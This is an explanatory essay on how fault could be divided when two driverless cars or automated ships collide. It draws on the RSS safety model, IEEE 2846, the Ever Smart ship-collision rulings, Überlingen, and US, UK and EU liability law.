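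By the same logic, a car *without* priority may merge if the other car can stop in time, which the three authors consider crucial in dense traffic. This approach suits rules that already depend on judging distance, such as California's rule for left turns, because RSS could define numerically how close is dangerous.

RSS helps much less at the four-way stop where two cars each logged themselves as arriving first. Each car's software would assume its own route had priority and expect the other car to wait. Once both had pulled out, RSS would require each to brake if it still could, which might well prevent the crash. If neither had room to brake, each would have complied with RSS as its maker applied it, and a judge would have to decide which car had priority before anyone could use the theorem to assign fault.

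Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a near tie, with one car 20 m from the junction and the other 20.1 m. They reply that the order matters only when the cars are a safe distance apart, and then it is obvious which is ahead. That deals with the danger of a collision, but it doesn't settle which of two cars waiting at their stop lines should go first. A designer could give neither car priority in a near tie. Both would then have to hold back, which would prevent the crash but leave them in a standoff.

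Programming the priority rules does not remove the problem. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a system that ranks its right-of-way rules, much as the Highway Code prototype does. By default, the system gives its own car the right of way at an intersection, but rules about red lights and traffic from the right can override this. If two such cars met in a situation that none of the exceptions covered, each system would give its own car priority. Courts have had similar trouble with ships when two navigation rules seem to apply at once.

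A central controller can assign right of way instead, as in Ocado's warehouses. *LIDSA* (2026) describes Dresner and Stone's original version of this idea, in which a car reserves a slot of space and time in the junction and the controller serves requests in order of arrival. That makes fault fairly easy to assign, but every car must be able to make a reservation, and most cars still have human drivers.

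### Who chooses the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, perhaps with different ones for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. They admit that there is a trade-off. The harder the braking the model allows for in the front car, the fewer crashes fall outside the model, but with no limit, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as already stopped. Mobileye makes a similar point about a residential street lined with parked cars. A car slow enough to stop for any child who might run out would block the street, so society has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

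No single set of numbers would suit every road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the required gap between two cars at 25 m/s for a range of braking abilities. The gap ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes following one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice following one with good grip. A car also cannot determine how hard the one in front can brake, because that depends on its tyres, any upgrades and even the driver's leg strength.

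The study, which Intel funded and one of its employees co-wrote, also found a gap in the formula. If the rear car has better brakes, the formula can count it as safe because it stops behind the front car, even though its calculated path passes through the front car. The study adds a correction for this. To handle the wide range of conditions, it proposes dividing driving into many narrow cases, such as a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at about 55 mph, each with its own settings. That makes the proof usable again. However, the parties could then argue about whether the car had chosen the right case, for example whether it should have expected ice on a bridge, and settling that would require the judgement about what is reasonable that the formula was supposed to replace.

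Other researchers look for the numbers in recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits from it for four kinds of situation. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) shows that different assumptions about which car must make room in a merge lead to very different unsafe zones, and suggests learning such assumptions from data. Rules based on recorded traffic would be closer to what drivers do and fairer to a car that drives like everyone else, but they could also excuse bad habits because they are common.

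Some customs don't involve distance. RSS, for example, attaches no meaning to a car inching forward at a four-way stop, as long as it stays out of the others' way. A company could program its cars to follow the customary priority instead of the written one, but this would help only if the other car's company did the same.

### What standards bodies and developers have done

In April 2022 the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846, which covers what a driverless car should assume about other road users. Jack Weast of Intel, one of the three people who had examined the RSS formula, had chaired the standard's working group for over two years (IEEE, 2022). Like RSS, the standard is based on reasonably foreseeable behaviour rather than the worst that is physically possible.

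IEEE 2846 does not supply the missing numbers. An overview by the working group, IEEE (2022), lists the properties a developer must set a limit for, such as the braking of the vehicle in front, but gives the limits only as symbols. At junctions it leaves right of way to traffic law and adds that other road users may violate right of way or give it up. The standard sets no pass marks and, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out, leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard's scope also excludes perception errors, which would be central to a dispute over whose log is right. The bold and cautious companies could probably both conform to the standard and still disagree about the crash at 25 m.

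In January 2022 the working group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule lets an automated lane-keeping system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure would raise the bold company's required gap from 15 m to nearly 18 m.

The working group later published guidance on choosing values in April 2025 and an amendment covering more situations and road users in May 2026. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies with a vote, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye or Intel.

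Mobileye still relies on RSS, which it describes as the basis of its cars' driving decisions, and invites outsiders to find situations RSS can't handle. Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz van uses the same system, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that Mobileye also plans to run its own service in an American city. Developers can also use RSS to supervise a different driving program. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a simple controller takes over when the gap becomes unsafe and hands back control once it is comfortably safe again. The same paper lists attributing liability as another use for RSS, but there is no sign yet of a court using it that way.

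## How do courts divide fault when two navigation rules seem to apply?

Before a formal model can assign fault at a junction, someone has to decide which priority rule applies. Courts have been making that decision for ships since the nineteenth century. In a recent English case, the container ship Ever Smart had collided with the tanker Alexandra 1. Both ships had recorded their movements and the owners agreed on the tracks, but the case still took seven years to resolve, largely because the courts disagreed about which rule had applied.

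### The collision off Jebel Ali

The port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, has an entrance channel 8.5 nautical miles long and a little under 370 m wide. Incoming ships pick up a pilot just outside its seaward end. On the night of 11 February 2015, port control told the Alexandra 1, a fully loaded tanker, to be at the entrance at 23:15 to meet its pilot. The pilot was still aboard the outbound Ever Smart, and the Alexandra 1 was to enter once the Ever Smart was clear.

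So the tanker's master waited, with the engines stopped or barely turning and the ship moving towards the entrance at one to two knots. The night was clear, and by about 23:19 the crews could have seen each other's lights from some six miles away. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court's ruling on the case, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) note that the compass bearing of each ship from the other then hardly changed for 23 minutes. Sailors treat a steady bearing as a warning, because a ship that keeps getting closer on the same bearing will eventually hit you.

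Fourteen minutes before the collision, the tanker's master overheard port control telling a tug to pass at least a mile behind a waiting tanker. He thought the instruction was for the Ever Smart, and concluded that it would turn left when it left the channel. This made no sense to him, but he didn't ask. Four minutes later the Ever Smart, probably pushed by the wind, strayed onto the left side of the channel and never returned to the right side.

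The pilot warned the Ever Smart's master to take care because there was a vessel to port, and had left the ship six minutes before the collision. After that, nobody on the bridge kept a proper lookout, and the master increased speed. Meanwhile, the tanker had reached the point where it would normally have turned right to line up with its own side of the channel. Its master kept going to leave room for the left turn he was expecting, and the ship moved slowly across the channel mouth. He put the engines full astern with two minutes left, to little effect. With 30 seconds left, he and the pilot told the Ever Smart to go hard to starboard. The Ever Smart's master said "what's that?" just before his ship, moving at 12.4 knots, struck the bow of the tanker, which was moving at 2.4 knots.

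### Which rule applied?

The international collision regulations include a crossing rule much like California's rule for a tie at a four-way stop. When two powered ships are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its right must take early and substantial action to keep well clear. The other must keep its course and speed. Under this rule, the tanker had to keep clear because the Ever Smart was on its right.

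The narrow channel rule requires a ship travelling along a channel to keep as far to the right as is safe and practicable, so that ships going opposite ways pass left side to left side. The Ever Smart had plainly broken it. The tanker's owners argued that the same rule governed their ship, which was about to enter the channel and only had to arrive on its own side. The Ever Smart's owners admitted their ship had been on the wrong side, but argued that the tanker should never have been so close.

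In 2017 Sir Nigel Teare, the judge in the Admiralty Court, agreed with the tanker's owners that the crossing rule did not apply. Judges in a 1962 English case and a 2013 Hong Kong case had reached similar conclusions about ships entering channels. He also thought that applying both rules would confuse sailors, because the crossing rule would have required the Ever Smart to hold its course while the other rule required it to move back to the right. He doubted that the tanker was on a course at all, since its direction of travel had varied between 81 and 127 degrees. He put 80% of the liability on the Ever Smart and 20% on the tanker, for the misunderstood radio call. The Court of Appeal upheld all of this in 2018.

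The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the lower courts about the law. Briggs and Hamblen held that a steady bearing is enough for the crossing rule to apply, even if a ship's course is erratic. Almost any vessel can check a bearing with a compass, whereas at night a crew may not notice another ship changing course. The tanker's owners argued that good seamanship could fill the gap if the rule did not apply. The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021), explains that the judges thought this less safe because each crew would have to act sensibly without knowing what the other was likely to do.

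Briggs and Hamblen also saw no real conflict between the rules. A ship can "keep its course" and still move back to its own side of a channel, because keeping course includes obeying the other regulations. They divided ships near a channel mouth into those passing it, those on their final approach and lining up to enter on their own side, and those waiting to enter. The narrow channel rule overrides the crossing rule only for ships on their final approach, and the tanker was still waiting. They drew the line there partly because other crews can see that a ship is lining up but can't see whether it intends to enter.

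Their most persuasive argument concerned a ship that approaches from the other side and has to cross the channel mouth to reach its own side. The narrow channel rule does not determine whether that ship or the one coming out should wait, so if the crossing rule did not apply, no rule would determine it.

The new test leaves some ambiguity. Teare (2022), to whom the Supreme Court returned the case, observed that courts will now inevitably have to ask whether a ship was on its "final approach". The tanker's lawyers had already used this ambiguity to argue that their ship could have turned towards the channel five minutes before the collision, which would have put it on its final approach and overridden the crossing rule. Teare accepted that such a turn might end the duty to keep clear, but it could not cancel an earlier breach.

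### From 80:20 to 70:30

Teare had to decide when the tanker should have acted. Two experienced mariners advised him that its crew should have recognised the danger 18 minutes before the collision, after watching the Ever Smart for five minutes. They said the ships should have passed at least 550 m apart, which required a substantial turn to the right no later than 15 minutes before the collision. Further simulations persuaded him that a turn 13 minutes before the collision would have been enough. The results depended on the Ever Smart's assumed movements, and he used a simulation in which it stayed on its own side of the channel, since the tanker's crew had no reason yet to expect otherwise.

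A turn towards the channel five minutes before the collision might well have prevented it. But the ships would have passed only about 90 to 230 m apart, so the turn would not have counted as early action. The tanker had therefore broken the crossing rule in addition to misunderstanding the radio.

As in *Jackson v Murray*, the court had to weigh causation and blameworthiness separately. In ship cases, causation includes both a ship's contribution to the collision and its contribution to the damage.

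Teare saw some force in the argument that the ships were about equally at fault for the collision. Each had broken a rule meant for its situation, and each had then failed to turn right. But the tanker's breach came first and allowed the ships to get close to each other, so he judged that the tanker had contributed more.

The Ever Smart contributed much more to the damage because it was going about five times as fast as the tanker. With a proper lookout, its crew would have slowed down substantially four minutes before the collision. Teare could not say whether that would have prevented the collision, but the impact would have been lighter. He concluded that the Ever Smart's greater contribution to the damage outweighed the tanker's greater contribution to the collision.

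He also found the Ever Smart much more blameworthy. The tanker's master had at least been watching, and a recording from his bridge captured his growing alarm. The Ever Smart's master had no excuse for failing to look. He had been told about a ship to port, and that ship was a very large, loaded tanker. The judge also held it against the Ever Smart that its crew knew, or should have known, that the tanker was waiting for a pilot.

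To turn these findings into percentages, Teare compared the Ever Smart's share of the blame with the tanker's. Twice the tanker's share would be too little. Four times would give 80:20 again, as if the tanker's breach of the crossing rule made no difference. Three times would give 75:25, which he considered arguable, and he admitted that "my mind has wavered". He settled on 70:30 because he thought 75:25 gave too little weight to the breach that had let the ships get close.

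These reasons explain why the tanker's share went up, but not why it rose by ten points rather than five. Earlier cases were little help. The Ever Smart's lawyers cited six in which the ship with priority had borne between 20% and 40% of the fault, and the tanker's lawyers cited others in which it had borne 60% or more. Teare doubted the value of such comparisons because the facts always differ.

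The regulations are also ambiguous about whether a ship with priority must act once it is clear that the other ship isn't keeping out of the way. Their wording is that it "may" act, but English courts have held that good seamanship can require it to. The Ever Smart's lawyers found that delegates negotiating the regulations in 1972 had voted 21 to 7 for "may" over a mandatory version. Teare was bound by the earlier decisions, but said he would have reached 70:30 either way, because other rules also required the Ever Smart to slow down.

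### A mistake that two courts had shared

The tanker's lawyers had what looks like a good argument for leniency. If the master had thought that the crossing rule did not apply, he could hardly be much to blame, because an Admiralty judge and all three judges in a unanimous Court of Appeal read the rule the same way.

Teare, who was one of the four, rejected this. The Supreme Court had interpreted the regulations so that all sailors could understand and apply them, and he thought it would be "unprincipled" to reduce the master's blame because the lower courts had made the same mistake. The lawyers also relied on a judgment from 1884, in which the judge asked whether a sailor ought to have realised that a rule applied. Teare replied that the judge had been thinking of ships hidden from each other by darkness or a headland. A sailor who can't see the other ship may be excused for not applying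 the rule, but the tanker's master could see the Ever Smart clearly.

Courts have good reason to be this strict, because the crossing rule is useful only if each crew can count on the other to read it the same way. If any plausible misreading reduced the blame, owners would also have an incentive to look for one after every collision.

Still, the ruling is hard to square with the idea that blame depends on what someone should have believed. It seems too much to expect a ship's master to work out in a few minutes what four judges, with expert advice and plenty of time, did not. A better defence of the result is that he didn't need to know which rule applied, because he could easily have turned away early, and this would have been safe under either reading. The regulations already require caution when the facts are in doubt. If a crew is unsure whether there is a risk of collision, it must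 assume that there is. Extending this to doubt about the rule would make the master blameworthy for not being cautious, even if his reading was reasonable.

His circumstances did reduce the blame. Port control had sent him to meet a pilot who was late, so it was natural to wait, and he was barely moving. He had not broken the crossing rule until 13 minutes before the collision. The tanker was also easy to avoid. If the Ever Smart had kept to its own side of the channel, the ships would have passed close to each other, about 140 m apart.

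Some of these facts had helped persuade the lower courts that the crossing rule did not apply, so the ambiguity did reduce the tanker's share of the fault, though only indirectly. The distinction makes some sense, because the Ever Smart's crew could have seen that the tanker was waiting but could not have known what its master believed about the regulations.

The master's misunderstanding of the radio call was a mistake of fact, but it was still a fault because he could have asked for clarification. Teare allowed some mitigation for this fault too, because the Ever Smart's position on the left side of the channel must have reinforced the master's belief that it would turn left.

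### What the percentages were worth

The Alexandra 1's recoverable loss was $9,308,595 and the Ever Smart's was $2,531,374. Each side owes the other a share of the other's loss equal to its own share of the fault, and the side that owes more pays the difference. With fault split 70:30, the Ever Smart's side owes 70% of $9.31 million, or $6.52 million, and the Alexandra 1's side owes 30% of $2.53 million, or $0.76 million. The Ever Smart's side therefore pays $5.76 million.

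| Division (Ever Smart : Alexandra 1) | Net payment to the Alexandra 1's side |
|---|---|
| 80:20, the 2017 decision | $6.94 million |
| 75:25, considered and rejected in 2022 | $6.35 million |
| 70:30, the 2022 decision | $5.76 million |
| 50:50, the rule before 1911 | $3.39 million |

Each percentage point was worth about $118,000, so winning in the Supreme Court saved the Ever Smart's side about $1.18 million before legal costs. The five points over which Teare wavered were worth about $590,000.

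Before the Maritime Conventions Act 1911, if both ships were to blame, English courts let each recover half of its loss, regardless of how much each was at fault. The dispute over the crossing rule would not have affected the payment under the old law, because both ships were at fault whether or not the crossing rule applied.

Equal division avoids arguments about degrees of fault, but it makes it much more important whether a ship was at fault at all. Suppose the misunderstood radio call had been the tanker's only fault, as the lower courts thought. Without that fault, the tanker's side would have recovered its full $9.31 million. Equal division would have cut that by $5.92 million, compared with $2.37 million under an 80:20 split. That is a large reduction for one misunderstanding, especially when the other ship had nobody looking out.

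American courts kept the rule of dividing losses equally for collisions at sea until 1975, the same year California adopted comparative fault for road accidents. British law still divides the loss equally when a court can't establish different degrees of fault. Equal division may be the most honest result when two agents' logs conflict and no other evidence shows which is right.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

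Aviation had a deadlier conflict between instructions on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone and covering two workstations, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, and the DHL crew followed their system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

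Each crew was obeying an instruction from a source it had reason to trust. The automatic system could keep the planes apart only if neither crew manoeuvred against its instructions, but the controller could not see those instructions. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines planes in January 2001.

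In late 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow the automatic system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. This resolves the conflict well, because a crew with seconds to react needs only to know which instruction to follow.

The new rule applied to later flights and did not make the Russian crew's earlier choice a breach. The Supreme Court's ruling on the crossing rule, by contrast, determined what a master should have done six years earlier. Courts can hardly avoid applying their rulings to past conduct, since they have to decide the case in front of them, but this means that one party is held liable under a rule that was clarified only after the collision.

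Fault for the Überlingen collision also extended well beyond the pilots. The investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, for tolerating a practice that left one controller on duty at night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. As with Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout, part of the problem was how a company had staffed a system people relied on.

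### What carries over to automated ships?

Software on automated cargo ships will have to interpret the same wording of the crossing rule that divided the English courts. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for these ships in May 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports, based on a February draft, that the code incorporates the existing collision regulations by reference.

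The code has been available for voluntary use since 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. A court can therefore examine the master's conduct, but this may not reveal much if the master was supervising from an office and the software chose the manoeuvre. The court may learn more by asking why the developer designed the software to apply the rule as it did.

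Who pays is less settled. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records one state's view that the code should stress liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with more autonomy. A binding version is due to take effect in 2032, though several delegations considered that date unrealistic and suggested 2036.

A program could apply some of the Supreme Court's reading quite easily by measuring whether a bearing is steady, although someone still has to decide how much change is "appreciable". The lower courts' reading would have needed another threshold, for how much a ship's direction may vary before it is no longer on a course. If two developers had set that threshold at 20 and 60 degrees, their programs would have classified the Alexandra 1 differently, because its direction varied by 46 degrees.

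A final approach is harder for software to recognise. The mariners advising Teare thought that if the tanker had turned towards the channel five minutes before the collision, the change would have been too small for the Ever Smart's crew to notice readily by eye or radar. A program on the Ever Smart might therefore have kept treating the tanker as a waiting ship that had to keep clear, while the tanker's program treated the tanker as entering the channel. Sending intentions by radio would help if the messages were clear and reached the right ship, but the call at Jebel Ali was misheard.

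A developer following the Court of Appeal between 2018 and 2021 would have programmed its ships to disregard the crossing rule while waiting outside a channel. Every ship in its fleet still running that version after the Supreme Court overturned the decision would make the same mistake. Under Teare's reasoning, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the courts had once agreed with it, and it would deserve less sympathy than the tanker's master because it would have had time to take legal advice and update the software.

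Programming ships to give way when in doubt can fail if both ships do it, though it would have been right for the Alexandra 1. If two ships on a collision course each cut their speed by the same proportion, the bearing between them stays steady and the collision is only delayed. This is why the crossing rule gives the ships different duties, and why both programs need to agree on which ship has which duty.

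Courts might also divide fault more evenly between two automated ships than they did after the Jebel Ali collision. Most of the Ever Smart's blame came from its crew's failure to keep a lookout, which should be rare on an automated ship with working sensors. If two such ships collide, each may have tracked the other perfectly and acted on a defensible reading of the rules. A judge would then have no gross carelessness to weigh against a misreading, and would find it harder to justify a 70:30 split over an equal one.

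## Who pays when two driverless vehicles collide?

The owners of the ships Ever Smart and Alexandra 1 were arguing over their own losses, but when two driverless cars collide, the first person to claim may be a passenger who had no say in what either car did. A legal system can allow that passenger to be paid before anyone decides which car had priority, and leave the companies to argue about that afterwards. California, Britain and the European Union differ in how far they do this.

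No court appears to have divided fault between the operators of two driverless vehicles. Existing law can still be applied to the crash at the four-way stop, where each company's car logged itself as arriving first and the northbound car's passenger broke a wrist.

### The passenger's claim in California

Suppose the northbound car is a robotaxi and its passenger has lost $50,000: $20,000 in medical bills and missed pay, and $30,000 for pain. She can sue both operators and both makers. There should be money to pay her, because California requires driverless-car companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages. Her claim against her own taxi's operator may be easier, because anyone who carries passengers for payment in California must use the "utmost care" for their safety, which is more than ordinary drivers owe each other.

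If a jury puts 60% of the fault on the eastbound company and 40% on the northbound one, each is liable for all of the $20,000 but only for its own share of the $30,000. The passenger can collect up to $38,000 from the eastbound company and the other $12,000 from the northbound one. The eastbound company can then recover $8,000 from the northbound company, so the eastbound company ends up paying $30,000 and the northbound one $20,000.

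An insurer that pays a claim for one of these companies usually takes over that company's right to claim against others, so it could sue the other operator or the maker of a faulty sensor. If the operator designed its own driving system, as Waymo did, there is no separate software maker to sue. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz runs on Mobileye's system, so after a crash the contract between the two companies might do more than any statute to determine who pays.

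American states disagree about who legally counts as the driver of a driverless car. In California, the operator is whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage. For a robotaxi, that is presumably the company. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator, but only for deciding whether the car had obeyed traffic law. These definitions are more useful for issuing traffic tickets than for compensating injuries, since a driving system has no money. The legal scholar James Goudkamp notes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that some states have gone further and made manufacturers liable for the damage.

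Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. They could not do this when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the notice carries no set penalty and police need not send the DMV a copy. A notice would rarely help the passenger with the broken wrist, because few officers will be watching when two cars reach a junction 0.2 seconds apart.

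### Three ways to judge the same manoeuvre

Before a jury can choose percentages, it needs a standard for judging each car.

A court could compare the car with a careful human driver. California presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that the law exists to prevent. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The eastbound car's company could point out that the car was following the DMV's own handbook. The company would probably still lose, because waiting was the careful choice under either rule.

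This test is often stricter than it sounds. According to Goudkamp, courts across the common-law world came to demand far more care than most motorists take, partly because they knew insurers would pay. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver.

Some legal scholars favour a second possibility, which is to compare the car with a reasonable machine. That standard would be stricter about reaction times and blind spots, since a good driving system looks in every direction at once, but it might be more lenient about failing to make eye contact. For an unclear priority rule, the jury would presumably ask how other companies had programmed their cars. If most had used the handbook's version, the eastbound car would look reasonable. But only a few companies run driverless cars, so the main evidence of what a reasonable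 machine does could be the other car in the crash.

Under the reasonable-machine test, a company also has less excuse for choosing one reading and ignoring the other, because its engineers have months to notice that the handbook and the statute differ.

Under strict product liability, the passenger would have to show that a car was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Some defects are obvious, as when a test car belonging to the driverless-car company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021 after harmless rounding errors shut down its driving system. A tie-break rule is different because it works exactly as its designers intended. California courts can still find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the company has to prove that they don't. If a two-second wait would have prevented the crash with almost no downside, both cars may be defective, including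 the one that had priority. The companies could reply that cars that hesitate at every near tie will end up in standoffs. That is a serious argument, but it is about engineering and depends little on which company read the priority rule correctly.

### What a jury did with a human and a maker

The closest thing to a precedent is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned driver assistance, not a driverless car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and severely injured him.

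Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the fault on McGee. According to Michigan Public (2025), they set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes $243 million for a third of the fault, nearly twice the full compensatory damages.

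The parties disagree about the total. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, or $387 million, so on their reading it would not reduce the bill.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida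 AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award.

The foundation's argument is weaker than it looks, because a jury can find a driver mostly responsible for a crash and also find that a company behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is a separate question, and the appeals court may well disagree with the jury on it.

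A jury could divide fault between two driverless operators in much the same way, but it could not assign any to a driver who was reaching for a phone. The appeal could also affect what counts as a defect. The Chamber of Commerce objects to any duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, it will be harder to find a driverless car defective because it cannot signal its planned movements to another company's car, when no company's cars can do that.

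### Britain pays first and argues later

The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to pay anyone injured in an accident that the insured vehicle causes while driving itself. The passenger does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The car only needs to have *partly* caused the accident. Both cars did at the four-way stop, so she could claim from either insurer. If her own carelessness contributed to her injury, for example because she wasn't wearing a seat belt, the court can reduce the payment.

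A court might still consider fault when deciding whether a car "caused" the crash. Suppose the northbound car had been crossing properly and the eastbound car had driven into its side. The crash would not have happened if the northbound car had stayed where it was, but a court might be reluctant to find that a car causes an accident by being in the way. The Act does not define causation further.

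The insurer that pays can then claim from anyone else who is liable to the passenger. It would have to prove negligence or a defect to recover from a maker, and Goudkamp notes that it is unsettled whether software counts as a product under Britain's existing consumer law. If the eastbound operator had failed to install an update it knew was critical to safety, its insurer would still have to pay the passenger but could recover the money from the operator, as far as the policy allowed.

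The Act contains no method for dividing a loss between the insurers of two driverless cars. Once one insurer has paid the passenger, anyone else who is liable to her is under "the same liability" to that insurer. The eastbound car's insurer is liable to her for the whole loss, so on a literal reading the northbound car's insurer could pay her and recover the full amount from the eastbound car's insurer. If the eastbound car's insurer paid first, it could do the same in reverse. An insurer with this right also loses the ordinary right to contribution, under which courts divide a loss according to each party's responsibility. The UK Parliament can hardly have intended insurers to race to settle, and a court would probably find a way to avoid that result.

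The Act's wording on damage to the cars themselves is also awkward. It excludes damage to "the automated vehicle", and Goudkamp notes that a very literal reading might prevent one automated vehicle's owner from claiming for damage done by another. He thinks it unlikely that Parliament meant that.

For now, the 2018 Act covers only vehicles on a government list. If a car is not on the list, the passenger must rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, however well the car drives itself. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Schedule 2* (2024) will replace the list with an authorisation system. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

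The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also uses the human comparison for regulation. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if a person in control of it would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, assuming nobody could prove anything about that person's state of mind. A company presumably could not defend its car by saying that the software had mistakenly registered it as the first to arrive. A company can lose its authorisation over an infraction, but the infraction does not determine who pays the passenger.

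Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will also be able to issue redress notices to a company that breaches its regulatory requirements. These notices can cover "inconvenience" or "annoyance" as well as loss. People stuck behind three robotaxis in a standoff would have almost no chance of winning a negligence claim, but they might get redress this way if a company had breached one of its requirements.

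### The European Union's new rules on defects

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products from 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market on or after that date, so most of the cars that crash in the next few years will still fall under the old rules.

Under the new rules, software is a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. That would include a robotaxi company that runs its own driving system. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The passenger could recover her whole loss from either manufacturer whose car was defective, because the other car's contribution does not reduce what she gets. National law determines how the two manufacturers then divide the loss.

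The passenger still has to prove the defect and that it caused her injury. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that its car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

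These rules would help her a great deal if a car had ignored a red light. At the four-way stop, neither car obviously malfunctioned, so she would probably have to argue that the tie-break rule itself was unsafe. The court may consider how other products "used together with" a product are likely to affect it. Two rival cars at a junction are not used together in the ordinary sense, but it would be strange to judge a car's tie-break rule without considering the cars it will meet.

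A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that resulted from complying with legal requirements. That defence would cover a car that did what the law required, but not obviously one that followed a permissible reading of the law when waiting would also have been lawful. The manufacturer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, since anyone can compare a handbook with a statute. If the manufacturer later changed the tie-break rule, the passenger could not prove a defect from that change alone, because a better version does not in itself make the earlier one defective.

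The directive does not cover an operator's wrecked robotaxi, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The operator would have to sue under its country's ordinary law.

### What can the logs prove?

A car's log can usually show how fast it was going, where it was, what its sensors detected and when it braked. Investigators can align the two cars' logs even if their clocks differ, because both cars recorded the same impact. The aligned logs still may not show which car arrived first.

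Suppose both cars slow down at 2 m/s² and stop at exactly the same moment. Each company's software counts its own car as stopped below 0.5 m/s. It measures other cars' speeds less precisely, so it counts them as stopped only below 0.1 m/s. Each car therefore records its own stop 0.25 seconds before coming to rest and the other car's stop 0.05 seconds before. In each log, the company's own car stops 0.2 seconds before the other, even though the clocks are perfect and neither company has been dishonest.

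An investigator could correct for this by applying one definition to both cars. But section 21800 is about entering the junction, not stopping. A car that pulls away at 1.5 m/s² takes more than a second to cover its first metre, so if the northbound car had stopped a metre further back and both cars started together, the eastbound car would have entered over a second earlier. The northbound car might then have had to yield, because the section also requires a driver to yield to a vehicle already in the junction. The logs could contain all these measurements, but someone would still have to decide which one determined priority, as in the Ever Smart case.

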